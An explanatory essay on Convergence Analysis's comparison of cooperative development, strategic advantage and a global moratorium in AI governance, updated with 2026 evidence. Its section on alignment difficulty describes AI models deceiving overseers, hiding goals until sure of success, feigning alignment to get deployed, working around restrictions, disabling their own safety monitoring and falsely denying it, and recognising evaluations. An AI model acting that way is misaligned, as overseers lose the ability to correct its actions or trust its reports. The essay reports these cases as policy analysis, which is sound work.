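# Convergence Analysis's comparison of three global AI governance strategies

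## What the report compares, and how

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke, is a report on how governments should steer the development of very powerful AI. They published it on 11 December 2024 for Convergence Analysis, which then described itself as an independent non-profit research organisation working to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanently ruined future. They wrote for policymakers and for what they call the AI governance community, the researchers and advocates who try to influence Western governments, US states such as California, international AI summits and the leading AI companies.

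Convergence Analysis compares three strategies. Under cooperative development, regulation and international agreements help trustworthy developers build defensive AI and spread it before dangerous AI spreads. Under strategic advantage, one state or a small alliance takes control of AI development and races to a lasting lead. Under a global moratorium, governments jointly halt or slow AI development above a set level of capability until safeguards exist.

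Convergence Analysis's main conclusion is that no strategy is best in every scenario. Cooperative development does best when powerful AI is far off and easy to align with human intentions, while strategic advantage becomes more favourable the sooner powerful AI is expected. A global moratorium is preferable when alignment is very hard and powerful AI is not far off. It also becomes more favourable when powerful AI is only about three years away, even if alignment is easier. A heat map shows these results, with time until powerful AI on one axis, the difficulty of alignment on the other, and a colour in each cell for the preferable strategy.

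The report received little attention. On LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership, a few readers raised objections and one of the authors answered some of them. The linkpost on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments. The chart is therefore largely untested by outside criticism, but it gives a definite answer for each combination of timeline and difficulty, and readers can compare those answers with what has happened since.

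### Why three strategies

The authors arrived at their three options by reviewing the governance literature and talking to experts. The options also closely match earlier work from the same organisation. Earlier in 2024, Katzke and Bullock had argued that people in AI governance should state a "theory of victory", an account of the safe end state they are aiming for and a plausible path to it. *Visions of Victory*, a page from a BlueDot online course, lists the candidates as a moratorium, a "Leviathan" (a single body that controls AI) and defensive acceleration. The three strategies in the comparison are more immediate, since they concern what advocates should push for now and in the coming years.

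*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, divides the field more finely, into nine "strategic visions". BlueDot describes them as lying on two axes, private against government control and centralised against distributed development. Cooperative development would cover a wide range of positions on these axes. Its most hands-off version has private firms building defensive technology while governments supply little more than incentives, and its most interventionist version, "soft nationalisation", has a few favoured developers working closely with the state. Finding that cooperative development is preferable in a given cell therefore leaves most of the institutional questions unanswered.

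IAPS also treats feasibility differently. Delaney and colleagues rate each vision on how achievable it is and on how it would affect three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Martin, Bullock and Katzke set feasibility aside when they colour their heat map. Both teams based their colours on judgement rather than measurement, and the IAPS table labels its red, yellow and green scores "overall subjective ratings".

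The two reports suit different readers. Delaney and colleagues look for policies that hold up under almost any vision, and they name better cybersecurity at AI developers as one. The value of a larger American lead over China depends on the vision, because such a lead looks less attractive to anyone who wants to preserve an international balance of power. For an official who has no idea how hard alignment is, a list of robust policies is probably more useful. The heat map better shows which discovery should change that official's mind. BlueDot's course page lists the IAPS report as required reading and Katzke and Bullock's earlier essay as optional, and does not list the 2024 comparison.

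### The timeline axis

One dimension of the comparison is the time until transformative AI (TAI), which Martin and colleagues define as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. A short timeline is under 5 years, a medium one 5 to 20, and a long one over 20. They considered timelines from about 3 years to more than 30.

These bands count years from the present, so the same forecast can fall into a different band as time passes. A forecast of TAI at the end of 2030 was in the medium band when the report came out and is in the short band now, in late 2026. The report's example of an extremely short timeline was 2027.

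Among measurements of where AI now stands on this axis, the Remote Labor Index is closest in spirit to the definition. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other strong models. Progress on this test has been very fast, but the latest result is still some way from TAI, because the best agent falls short on more than half of the projects and freelance commissions are only part of what remote workers and scientists do.

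Forecasts spread across the whole axis, partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). That is about a year away, nearer than any date considered in Convergence Analysis's comparison. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much more demanding milestone. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. Both dates are in the long band, though 2047 is only just inside it.

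TAI in the report's sense probably comes after Legg's milestone, since full replacement at *any* relevant task is more than a minimal standard, and before the institute's, since replacing a remote worker does not require outperforming the top tenth of every profession. So neither forecast can be placed directly on the chart. The institute's panel also answered in April and May, months before the 41.3% result. A rise of that size in thirteen months makes a wait of more than twenty years seem less likely, although the last few kinds of work could be much slower to automate than the first. On balance, the short band deserves more weight than the long one, and the medium band is still a real possibility.

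### The difficulty axis

The other axis comes from Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, had described a spectrum of possible worlds in which alignment ranges from very easy to impossible, and Martin turned it into a ten-step scale. Each step is a scenario in which a particular technique, together with the easier ones below it, is enough to make TAI reliably do what its overseers intend. The 2024 report groups the steps into three bands.

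| Levels | Techniques that would suffice | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (easy) | Ordinary training (1); careful feedback from human raters (2); added feedback from AI that simulates human judgement (3) | The system learns a near miss of the intended goal, or exploits a badly specified reward, without hiding it |
| 4–7 (moderate) | AI-assisted oversight of work that people cannot judge unaided (4–5); interpretability tools that inspect the system's internal processes (6); contained experiments on dangerous systems (7) | The system behaves well where it expects detection; higher up, it conceals a long-term goal or resists training |
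| 8–10 (hard) | New theory worked out in advance (8); a replacement for deep learning (9); nothing (10) | Capabilities jump suddenly, methods that worked on weaker systems stop working, and there may be no second attempt |

The boundary after level 3 rests on an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She argues that if a system understands its own situation and earns perfect marks from human raters, it has probably learned to produce whatever they will approve of rather than to pursue the goal they had in mind, and better marks will not reveal the difference. The boundary after level 7 follows Nate Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in generality and strategic awareness that makes earlier alignment methods obsolete.

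Martin's follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), uses invented cases to illustrate the middle of the scale. An assistant named Helper answers accurately whenever its overseers can check. When asked whether a new economic policy will widen the deficit, it gives the false answer they would like to hear, because nobody can catch the lie in time to penalise it. Helper is at level 4 or 5, and better oversight could correct its behaviour. A factory scheduler named Planner is at level 6. It wants more computing power, but it does its job superbly and passes up small chances to cheat, waiting until it is sure of success. No behavioural test would expose Planner, so overseers would have to examine its internal workings.

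At the easy end of the scale, high scores on truthfulness tests and reliable refusals of dangerous requests are decent evidence that a system is safe. Towards the hard end, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* warns, even long, realistic simulations combined with interpretability tools may give false reassurance. A rule requiring companies to pass safety tests is therefore very useful if alignment is easy, but not very useful if it is hard.

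The scale is ordinal, so level 6 is harder than level 5 by an unspecified amount. Areas on the heat map therefore have no meaning, and a strategy that fills a third of the chart is not necessarily right in a third of the likely worlds. The jumps from level 5 to 6 and from level 7 to 8 seem big to Martin. The second coincides with a band boundary, but the first falls in the middle of the moderate band, so that band contains two rather different situations. The report is not entirely consistent about the bands, and one passage counts level 4 as easy.

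In 2024 Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a failure of level 4 or above outside constructed tests. The follow-up's real-world example was an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing use. Martin put that at levels 1 to 3 because the system did not try to avoid detection. The best example from a constructed test came from Apollo Research, an evaluation group, which instructed OpenAI's o1-preview model to pursue a given goal above all else. The model then reasoned that it should choose the option its testers favoured, get deployed, and pursue the goal afterwards. Martin thought this showed little more than that such behaviour was possible, since the testers had prompted for it and left out many of the ordinary safeguards.

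The disclosures of 2026 are harder to dismiss. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model acted deceptively and harmfully towards a real software project. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). Soon afterwards, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. One of those agents falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026).

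Even so, this evidence doesn't establish which level of Martin's scale we are on, because the scale sorts worlds by the remedy that would work, and the same misbehavior could call for different remedies. An agent that disables a monitor may have learned from sloppy training to finish the job by any means, which more careful feedback would correct (level 2 or 3). Or it may behave only when it expects to be caught (level 4 or 5). OpenAI said that its two cases could be "benign" over-persistence and that it had no satisfying explanation. The British test has the same weakness as Apollo's, because some protections were missing. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) notes that the test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off.

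The results were just as ambiguous when the institute replayed its scenario with newer Claude models. The models attacked less often, as one would expect if ordinary fixes work, but they also said more often that they were being tested, as one would expect if models are learning when to behave. The problem has since grown worse. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the institute (December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

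The scale's levels describe what TAI will require, and current models are not yet TAI, so treating them as TAI would be too generous a reading of the scale. The 2026 cases make it hard to believe that alignment will come by default, and they lend some support to the lower half of the moderate band. They provide almost no evidence about levels 8 to 10, where by definition the behaviour of weaker systems is a poor guide to that of stronger ones.

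### How the authors filled the cells

Martin and colleagues judge the strategies against a ranked list of goals. The first is to avoid human extinction and any permanent future in which suffering outweighs flourishing. The second is to avoid locking in a future much worse than humanity could have had, such as a surveillance state that is secure against catastrophe and tolerable for most of its people but run by an unaccountable elite. The third is to avoid locking in any values unnecessarily, even good ones, and the last is to leave room for continued moral and political progress. They offer these as heuristics that people of many moral outlooks could accept. The list has an order but no weights, so it doesn't settle how much added risk of permanent authoritarian rule would be worth a small cut in the risk of extinction. The choice between strategic advantage and the other two strategies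 is close to that trade-off, and the authors have to make it by judgement.

Convergence Analysis assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle. It estimates that cooperative development would be the easiest strategy for the governance community to persuade the relevant actors to adopt, followed by strategic advantage and then a moratorium, but the chart leaves out this ordering. The chart also depends on the assumptions that good-faith dealings with China are possible, that countries could coordinate to slow AI down if the evidence were strong enough, that regulators could write safety rules that work, and that bad actors will not always capture a military-industrial AI project.

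The imagined reader also starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies. The authors call this assumption unrealistic but use it to isolate the effect of the two axes. They say someone who opposes strategic advantage because it could start a war should still oppose it, but less strongly where timelines are short and alignment is easy. The colours are therefore better read as reasons to adjust an existing opinion than as verdicts. The authors depart somewhat from this indifference when they explain the chart, arguing that cooperative development has the fewest inherent risks and should be the default wherever it can work.

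Each cell is coloured as if its timeline and difficulty were known for certain, and one author conceded on LessWrong that uncertainty would favour a moratorium more than the chart suggests. The colours record what three people concluded after arguing through the cases, without a model or a survey of experts, so the exact position of a border between two colours should carry very little weight.

Convergence Analysis keeps the chart to two dimensions by tying two other variables that often come up in arguments about AI risk to the existing axes. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating little of the economy to automating all of it, or from below human ability to far above it. Convergence Analysis expects long timelines to bring slow takeoffs, since a longer path from today's systems to TAI implies more gradual progress. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to cause harm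 with widely available AI compared with preventing it. Convergence Analysis argues that harder alignment tilts this balance towards offence, because reliable defensive systems become harder to build and rogue ones become more threatening. Shorter timelines also favour offence, because getting a whole society to adopt better cybersecurity, lawfully and by consent, takes longer than equipping a single attacker with a working tool.

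These links are plausible as tendencies, but they don't always hold. The authors describe how a long pause could end in a sudden leap if chips kept improving while frontier research stood still and developers then ran new algorithms on far stronger hardware. That would be a long timeline with a fast takeoff. The link between alignment difficulty and the offence-defence balance is weaker still. The difficulty scale already includes a judgement about how powerful an aligned AI must be to make the world safer. Stephen McAleese had suggested plotting that separately, but *How difficult is AI Alignment?* rejects the suggestion because people who expect alignment to be hard also tend to think that more powerful protective systems are necessary. That is largely a fact about which opinions people tend to hold together, and the two may not be linked in reality. When a reader objected that the required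 power depends more on the offence-defence balance than on alignment, the author agreed, called the balance "maybe the most important" factor overall and added that it is extremely difficult to predict. The heat map also has no cell for the coherent view that alignment is easy but engineered pathogens will outrun any vaccine.

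## Cooperative development

Cooperative development is the closest of the three strategies to what Western governments were already doing in 2024. Reporting rules, AI safety institutes and international summits all fit the strategy, which adds a deliberate effort to build defences with AI. It assumes that dangerous capabilities will probably spread eventually, so the defences have to be in place first. Its supporters often call this defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones.

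### From rules to defences

The strategy starts with regulation through transparency requirements, outside assessments and international standards, which should help trustworthy developers stay ahead. Those developers then align their systems and use them for defensive work, such as fixing security flaws, countering new pathogens and automating alignment research. They also provide decision-support AI, which forecasts the effects of a policy or assesses a rival's intentions and might help governments avoid a race or a war.

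The rest of society then has to adopt these defences in time. Aligned systems would also take over profitable work that a rogue system could otherwise do, leaving it less money and influence to gain. Humans keep the final say for as long as possible. Martin and colleagues consider this more important here than under strategic advantage, because several competing AI systems with independent authority could pull their owners into a runaway race.

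The strategy's supporters disagree about the role of the state. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, leaves defensive technology mostly to private developers. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, favours many of the same technologies but puts more emphasis on government use of AI, which could improve official decisions and strengthen the checks on official power. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines a responsible developer that builds defences for the government and deploys them early. Anthropic's "Checklist" gives the state the largest role. The company would verify that its technology was aligned, then hand it over to the government or some other more accountable decision-maker.

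That last version is close to strategic advantage. Convergence Analysis warns that if the leading projects are all in one country and its government takes control of their technology, cooperative development could turn into strategic advantage without anyone choosing it. International agreements are supposed to prevent this. They matter most when AI advances quickly and spreads slowly. This is a problem for the strategy, because the gap between the leader and everyone else gives defenders time but also tempts the leader to race for dominance.

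### Where the heat map favours it

Easy alignment helps the strategy because many developers can then build reliable defensive systems, fewer systems go rogue, and ordinary regulation can enforce the necessary standards. As alignment gets harder, regulators have to act on ambiguous evidence, every leading developer needs a strong safety culture, and the state probably has to be more involved.

More time helps however hard alignment is, and on long enough timelines Convergence Analysis prefers cooperative development at every level of difficulty. Researchers might find a safer way to build AI, international cooperation might grow, and people would benefit from weaker systems in the meantime. Campaigning for a moratorium decades early could also waste political capital. This argument is convincing at level 8 or 9 of the difficulty scale, where some new approach would work. At level 10 no approach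 would work, so cooperation can only be a way to wait until a ban becomes necessary.

Very short timelines rule the strategy out. Developers and states that expect TAI within about three years have too strong an incentive to race or to break their agreements. Society would also have too little time to adopt the defences.

### How long a lead is enough?

Cooperative development depends on lead time, the period between when responsible developers have a capability and when irresponsible actors get it. Convergence Analysis gives no figures for lead time, but suppose that responsible developers are 6 months ahead and that defences take 9 months to deploy, starting on the first day of the lead. Society is then exposed for 3 months. Cutting deployment to 6 months or extending the lead to 9 would eliminate the exposure. If the developer spends 2 months testing the system before letting defenders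 use it, the exposure grows to 5 months.

One rough measure of the real lead is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when its weights came out in November, and this is the better figure here because attackers gain the capability on the day of release. If deployment took 9 months, a 64-day lead would leave about 7 months of exposure.

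The lead in cybersecurity is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), reached that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. On the same assumption about deployment, the exposure would be 2 to 3 months. In July the UK AI Security Institute had measured 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

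These gaps are an imperfect measure of the lead in the strategy. Raschka compares public releases and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so defenders with early access could have a longer lead than the measured gaps. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could eliminate the lead. Publishing weights doesn't make a developer irresponsible, but it gives irresponsible people access to the model.

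### Project Glasswing

The closest thing so far to a trial of cooperative development began sixteen months after Convergence Analysis published its comparison, so others have to apply the comparison's argument to it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners were to secure important software before attackers had a similar model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

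The head start was short, as Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, between four and five months after the launch. In Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as another model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai itself acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

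By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing them was much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). It was early to judge, since the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before disclosure had not ended.

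The later figures are not much better, though people dispute them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects to part of this criticism because the ledger covers only open-source work and misses whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher figure from Anthropic, 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. That is still only about one in eight, three months after GLM-5.3 came out.

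The delay therefore depends heavily on who does the repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, but volunteer maintainers were already overloaded before the reports arrived. Paying for more maintainers might help the strategy as much as a longer lead. This favours the versions in which the state plays an active role, because a company that depends on free software has little reason to pay for repairs that also benefit its competitors.

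Fast repairs can also help attackers if a fix is published before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 analyze fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Subtracting the lead from the deployment time therefore understates the danger.

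In June, well before these results, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that restricting access was already pointless. That goes too far, because Barry still found a lead of six to seven months in October, and partners such as Mozilla made good use of their head start. Open weights can help defenders too. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping. Keeping the best tools with a few trusted companies can leave other defenders worse off.

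### Weak rules, careless laboratories and bad-faith rivals

Sceptics of regulation expect the rules to burden careful companies and miss the real dangers, either because industry captures the regulator or because nobody can measure alignment well enough to regulate it. This could create false security. Martin and colleagues reply that international rules have worked in aviation and nuclear non-proliferation, and that the British institute was already preparing tests for deceptive AI while that threat was still hypothetical. Plane crashes are public, and investigators can learn from each one, so aviation is a good precedent if alignment is easy. The reply gets weaker as alignment gets harder, because a system that behaves well until it is sure of success provides no such lessons.

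American state law shows how much regulation has been politically possible. When the comparison came out, California's governor had recently vetoed SB 1047, a bill that Convergence Analysis thought could have acted as a moratorium on any model whose developer couldn't show it was safe. California has since passed SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes both as mainly transparency laws, which essentially require companies to publish the kind of safety policies they were already publishing voluntarily.

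The details still improve on voluntary promises. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report safety incidents, and that New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has gone further with a law that also takes effect in 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

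Three large states that had no binding rules in 2024 now have them, but these rules require less than SB 1047 would have. They mostly produce information, which is useful for the first step of the strategy. They don't get defences built or adopted, and no state law required Glasswing, which was a company's initiative. The rules can also do little about weights that a company in China has already published.

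Another objection is that laboratories will cut corners to gain a competitive advantage. Convergence Analysis answers that public pressure, market incentives and oversight can restrain companies, so the strategy doesn't depend on their good character. But somebody still has to decide which developers deserve a lead, and the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 make that harder. Convergence Analysis also mentions the worry that civilian rules will do nothing to stop military projects from building dangerous models, but it offers no specific reply.

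If China or another rival negotiates in bad faith, the careful side may lose its lead by cooperating. Convergence Analysis points to climate agreements and to growing international concern about AI. Climate is a discouraging example, since countries have often missed their targets with few consequences, and a state that secretly broke an AI agreement could gain far more. As GLM-5.3 shows, a rival can also shorten the lead without bad faith, just by publishing its work openly.

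### Does it keep the other options open?

Convergence Analysis makes cooperative development its default partly because this strategy avoids the concentrated power of strategic advantage and the lost benefits of a moratorium, but mainly because governments can switch to another strategy later. Convergence Analysis judges the possible switches as follows.

| From | To | Feasible? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
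| Cooperative development | Global moratorium | Yes, fairly directly | Governments can tighten existing controls on frontier models step by step |
| Cooperative development | Strategic advantage | Yes | It involves few irreversible commitments |
| Strategic advantage | Either of the others | Very difficult | Racing alone destroys the trust that cooperation needs |
| Global moratorium | Cooperative development | Perhaps | Some moratorium plans end this way, though lifting a pause could bring a sudden leap |
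| Global moratorium | Strategic advantage | Apparently not | The authors give no specific reason |

The argument that cooperative development preserves options is persuasive when the alternative is strategic advantage. A government that cooperates can still start a race later, but if it races first, others may not trust its offer to stop. The comparison with a moratorium is less clear, because a pause also preserves options, including the option of never building the technology.

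Cooperative development also makes it harder to switch to another strategy later. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a later moratorium could block new models but could not withdraw that one. A later bid for strategic advantage needs a lead, which the spread of capabilities will have reduced. Governments also need a reason to switch, and if AI systems hide their misalignment, governments may discover it too late or not at all.

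Winter and Charlie Bullock (not the Justin Bullock who co-wrote the comparison) advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They propose confidential reporting to government, whistleblower protection, more model testing, better security for model weights, and hiring far more experts. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that governments will have to oversee it eventually, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

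The two proposals overlap, but Convergence Analysis is mainly concerned with whether one strategy forecloses another, while Winter and Bullock care about whether a government could carry out any of them competently. They argue that their approach makes sense whether one agrees with Buterin or with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects a government-run "AGI Manhattan Project". Their example of a rule that would have become outdated is SB 1047, which covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated that threshold much faster than a legislature.

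If institutions take a long time to build, the default is less flexible than it appears in the table. A hands-off version of cooperative development leaves a moratorium legally possible, but governments would struggle to run one at short notice without inspectors, tests or reporting channels. Flexibility is therefore a much stronger argument for the versions that build state capacity early.

The same capacity would also serve a government that wanted to seize control of AI for itself. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list and suggest that officials be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also reject a moratorium on its merits and see no realistic chance of one in the near future, so it is hardly an option they would want to preserve. Convergence Analysis, by contrast, favors starting with cooperation in large part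 because it would be easy to move from there to a moratorium.

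## Strategic advantage

Supporters of strategic advantage doubt that society can adopt defences before dangerous AI reaches everyone, so they want to stop it from spreading. Only a government with a very large lead could do that. The United States, probably with close allies, would nationalise its leading AI laboratories or tie them so closely to the state that the effect would be much the same. It would gather talent and computing power into one project and slow rivals with export controls and possibly cyber operations. Once the project had built aligned TAI, well ahead of anyone else, the government would use it to build defences and to keep others from building dangerous systems.

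### Two arguments for centralisation

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the American government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to exist by 2030. On that schedule, he argues, private companies shouldn't be the developers, because they can't protect their models from Chinese spies, their chief executives would hold power comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and competition would discourage them from slowing down when something looked wrong. A single project could delay a training run by a few months if it was far enough ahead. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he describes this lead as a margin of error.

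Aschenbrenner allows that ordinary regulation may suit slower progress, so the argument is much weaker if TAI is decades away. The government would not have to literally nationalise the laboratories, which could work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does, after a nominally voluntary merger. Other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, much as under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that such a project will happen, whether or not it goes well. That prediction is a weak reason to campaign for one, although an early start might be less chaotic than a late one.

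Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes an argument about misuse that doesn't depend on a date. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he compares AI to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People would not all agree to leave the glasses off, and a few malicious users would be enough to force society to change its norms, build thicker walls or police the wearers. If attacks get easier faster than society adapts, Hammond foresees either an "AI Leviathan", a global power that keeps order through constant surveillance, or the collapse of existing states.

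Convergence Analysis counts Hammond among the strategy's proponents, but his essay warns against centralisation. He suggests that faster work on defensive AI may be the best way to avoid the Leviathan, a position close to cooperative development. His argument supports a weaker claim, that people will demand central control anyway if defences fail. In that case, planned and accountable control might be better than control that a government improvises after a catastrophe.

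### Which scenarios favour it

In their summary, Martin and colleagues favour strategic advantage when alignment is easy and TAI is less than five years away. Even a hurried project could then expect to control its system, while the rest of society would have too little time to prepare for misuse. If TAI is very near, however, they lean towards a moratorium.

Their fuller analysis extends the preference to longer timelines at levels 5 and 6 of the alignment difficulty scale. At those levels, regulation may not make several competing companies careful enough, even with years to try, whereas a central project can put as much effort into alignment research as it likes. At level 8 or above, where alignment is very hard, the case for a central project fails because whoever wins the race gets a system that nobody can control.

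The extension is more convincing at level 5 than at level 6. A project in a hurry with a level 6 system like Planner would see good results and no obvious reason to wait. The project has more freedom to be careful under central control, but it also has a strong motive to rush because it is racing.

Starting too early can also backfire. If TAI is fifteen years away, a national project announced now would alarm rivals into starting their own, and they would have fifteen years to catch up. The first country would have brought TAI closer without securing a lead. If TAI is four years away, rivals have less time to respond, and the race takes away less time for safety research.

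### The dangers of a single project

If one of several developers produces a misaligned system, the others may be able to help contain it, but a central project has no such backup. A central project could also fail if its system were obedient but the officials in charge used it to stay in power. Convergence Analysis answers that a good design would include civilian oversight and independent checks, and cites NASA as a safety-conscious government programme. That example is awkward because investigators partly blamed NASA's management for the loss of two space shuttles.

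The pressure to cut safety work would be greatest when a rival was catching up or when alignment proved harder than expected, and by then a government could not easily switch to another strategy. Theft makes a rival more likely to catch up. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of research into how to secure a national project, describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

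A rival that could not steal the technology might attack the project instead. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could retaliate after a first strike. If superintelligence might let one country disarm the other, the threatened country has a reason to destroy data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Sarah Kreps is more hopeful in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that much of the danger comes from the long period when nobody knows how close AGI is, so reaching it sooner could reduce miscalculation. But a country that fears for its deterrent has the most reason to strike once its rival is clearly about to succeed. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners.

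One LessWrong reader complained that the comparison gave too little weight to the arms race. The reader argued that the strategy makes sense only for someone confident that alignment is easy, that their side will win, and that the world will be better off if it does. Moderate confidence in each isn't enough, because three independent claims that are each 80% likely will all be true only about half the time. The reader added that an AI that faithfully obeys its creator can still behave unethically, and that people too readily assume an American winner would use it better than a Chinese one.

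Martin replied that moderately difficult alignment would also suffice, and that the key question is whether central control by anyone is better than letting powerful AI spread to malicious people. Martin thinks American control would be better than Chinese control, but said this alone would not remotely justify the strategy. Its supporters also need good evidence that an arms race is coming regardless of what they recommend.

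If control by anyone is better than proliferation, Americans should be willing to help China if China is ahead, but few supporters of the strategy would accept that. The comparison also leaves out the period before anyone wins the race, when there are at least two rushed projects, each with an incentive to steal from the other.

### Is racing rational?

Much therefore depends on whether the race is unavoidable. AI Impacts points out that people may be making a mistake by racing, so the fact that they are doing it doesn't show that it best serves their own interests. A simple game in which two states each decide whether to stop or race makes the question more precise. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states.

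| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that the rival stops. Stopping is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so stopping is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to stop. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which both states want joint restraint but neither wants to be the only one that stops.

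If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q, which is always 1 more than stopping. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both stopped. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that is certain its rival will stop does better by racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real situation is a trust dilemma. Katzke also co-wrote the comparison, which came out in the same month. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' own assumptions: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, rivals will try to steal the research or, if they can't, to stop the project by force. Rivals might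 hold back if they thought they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. A leap in capability sudden enough to defeat every other military would also be especially hard to control. And a government that did control such a system could overpower its own citizens as well as foreign armies, which would endanger the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

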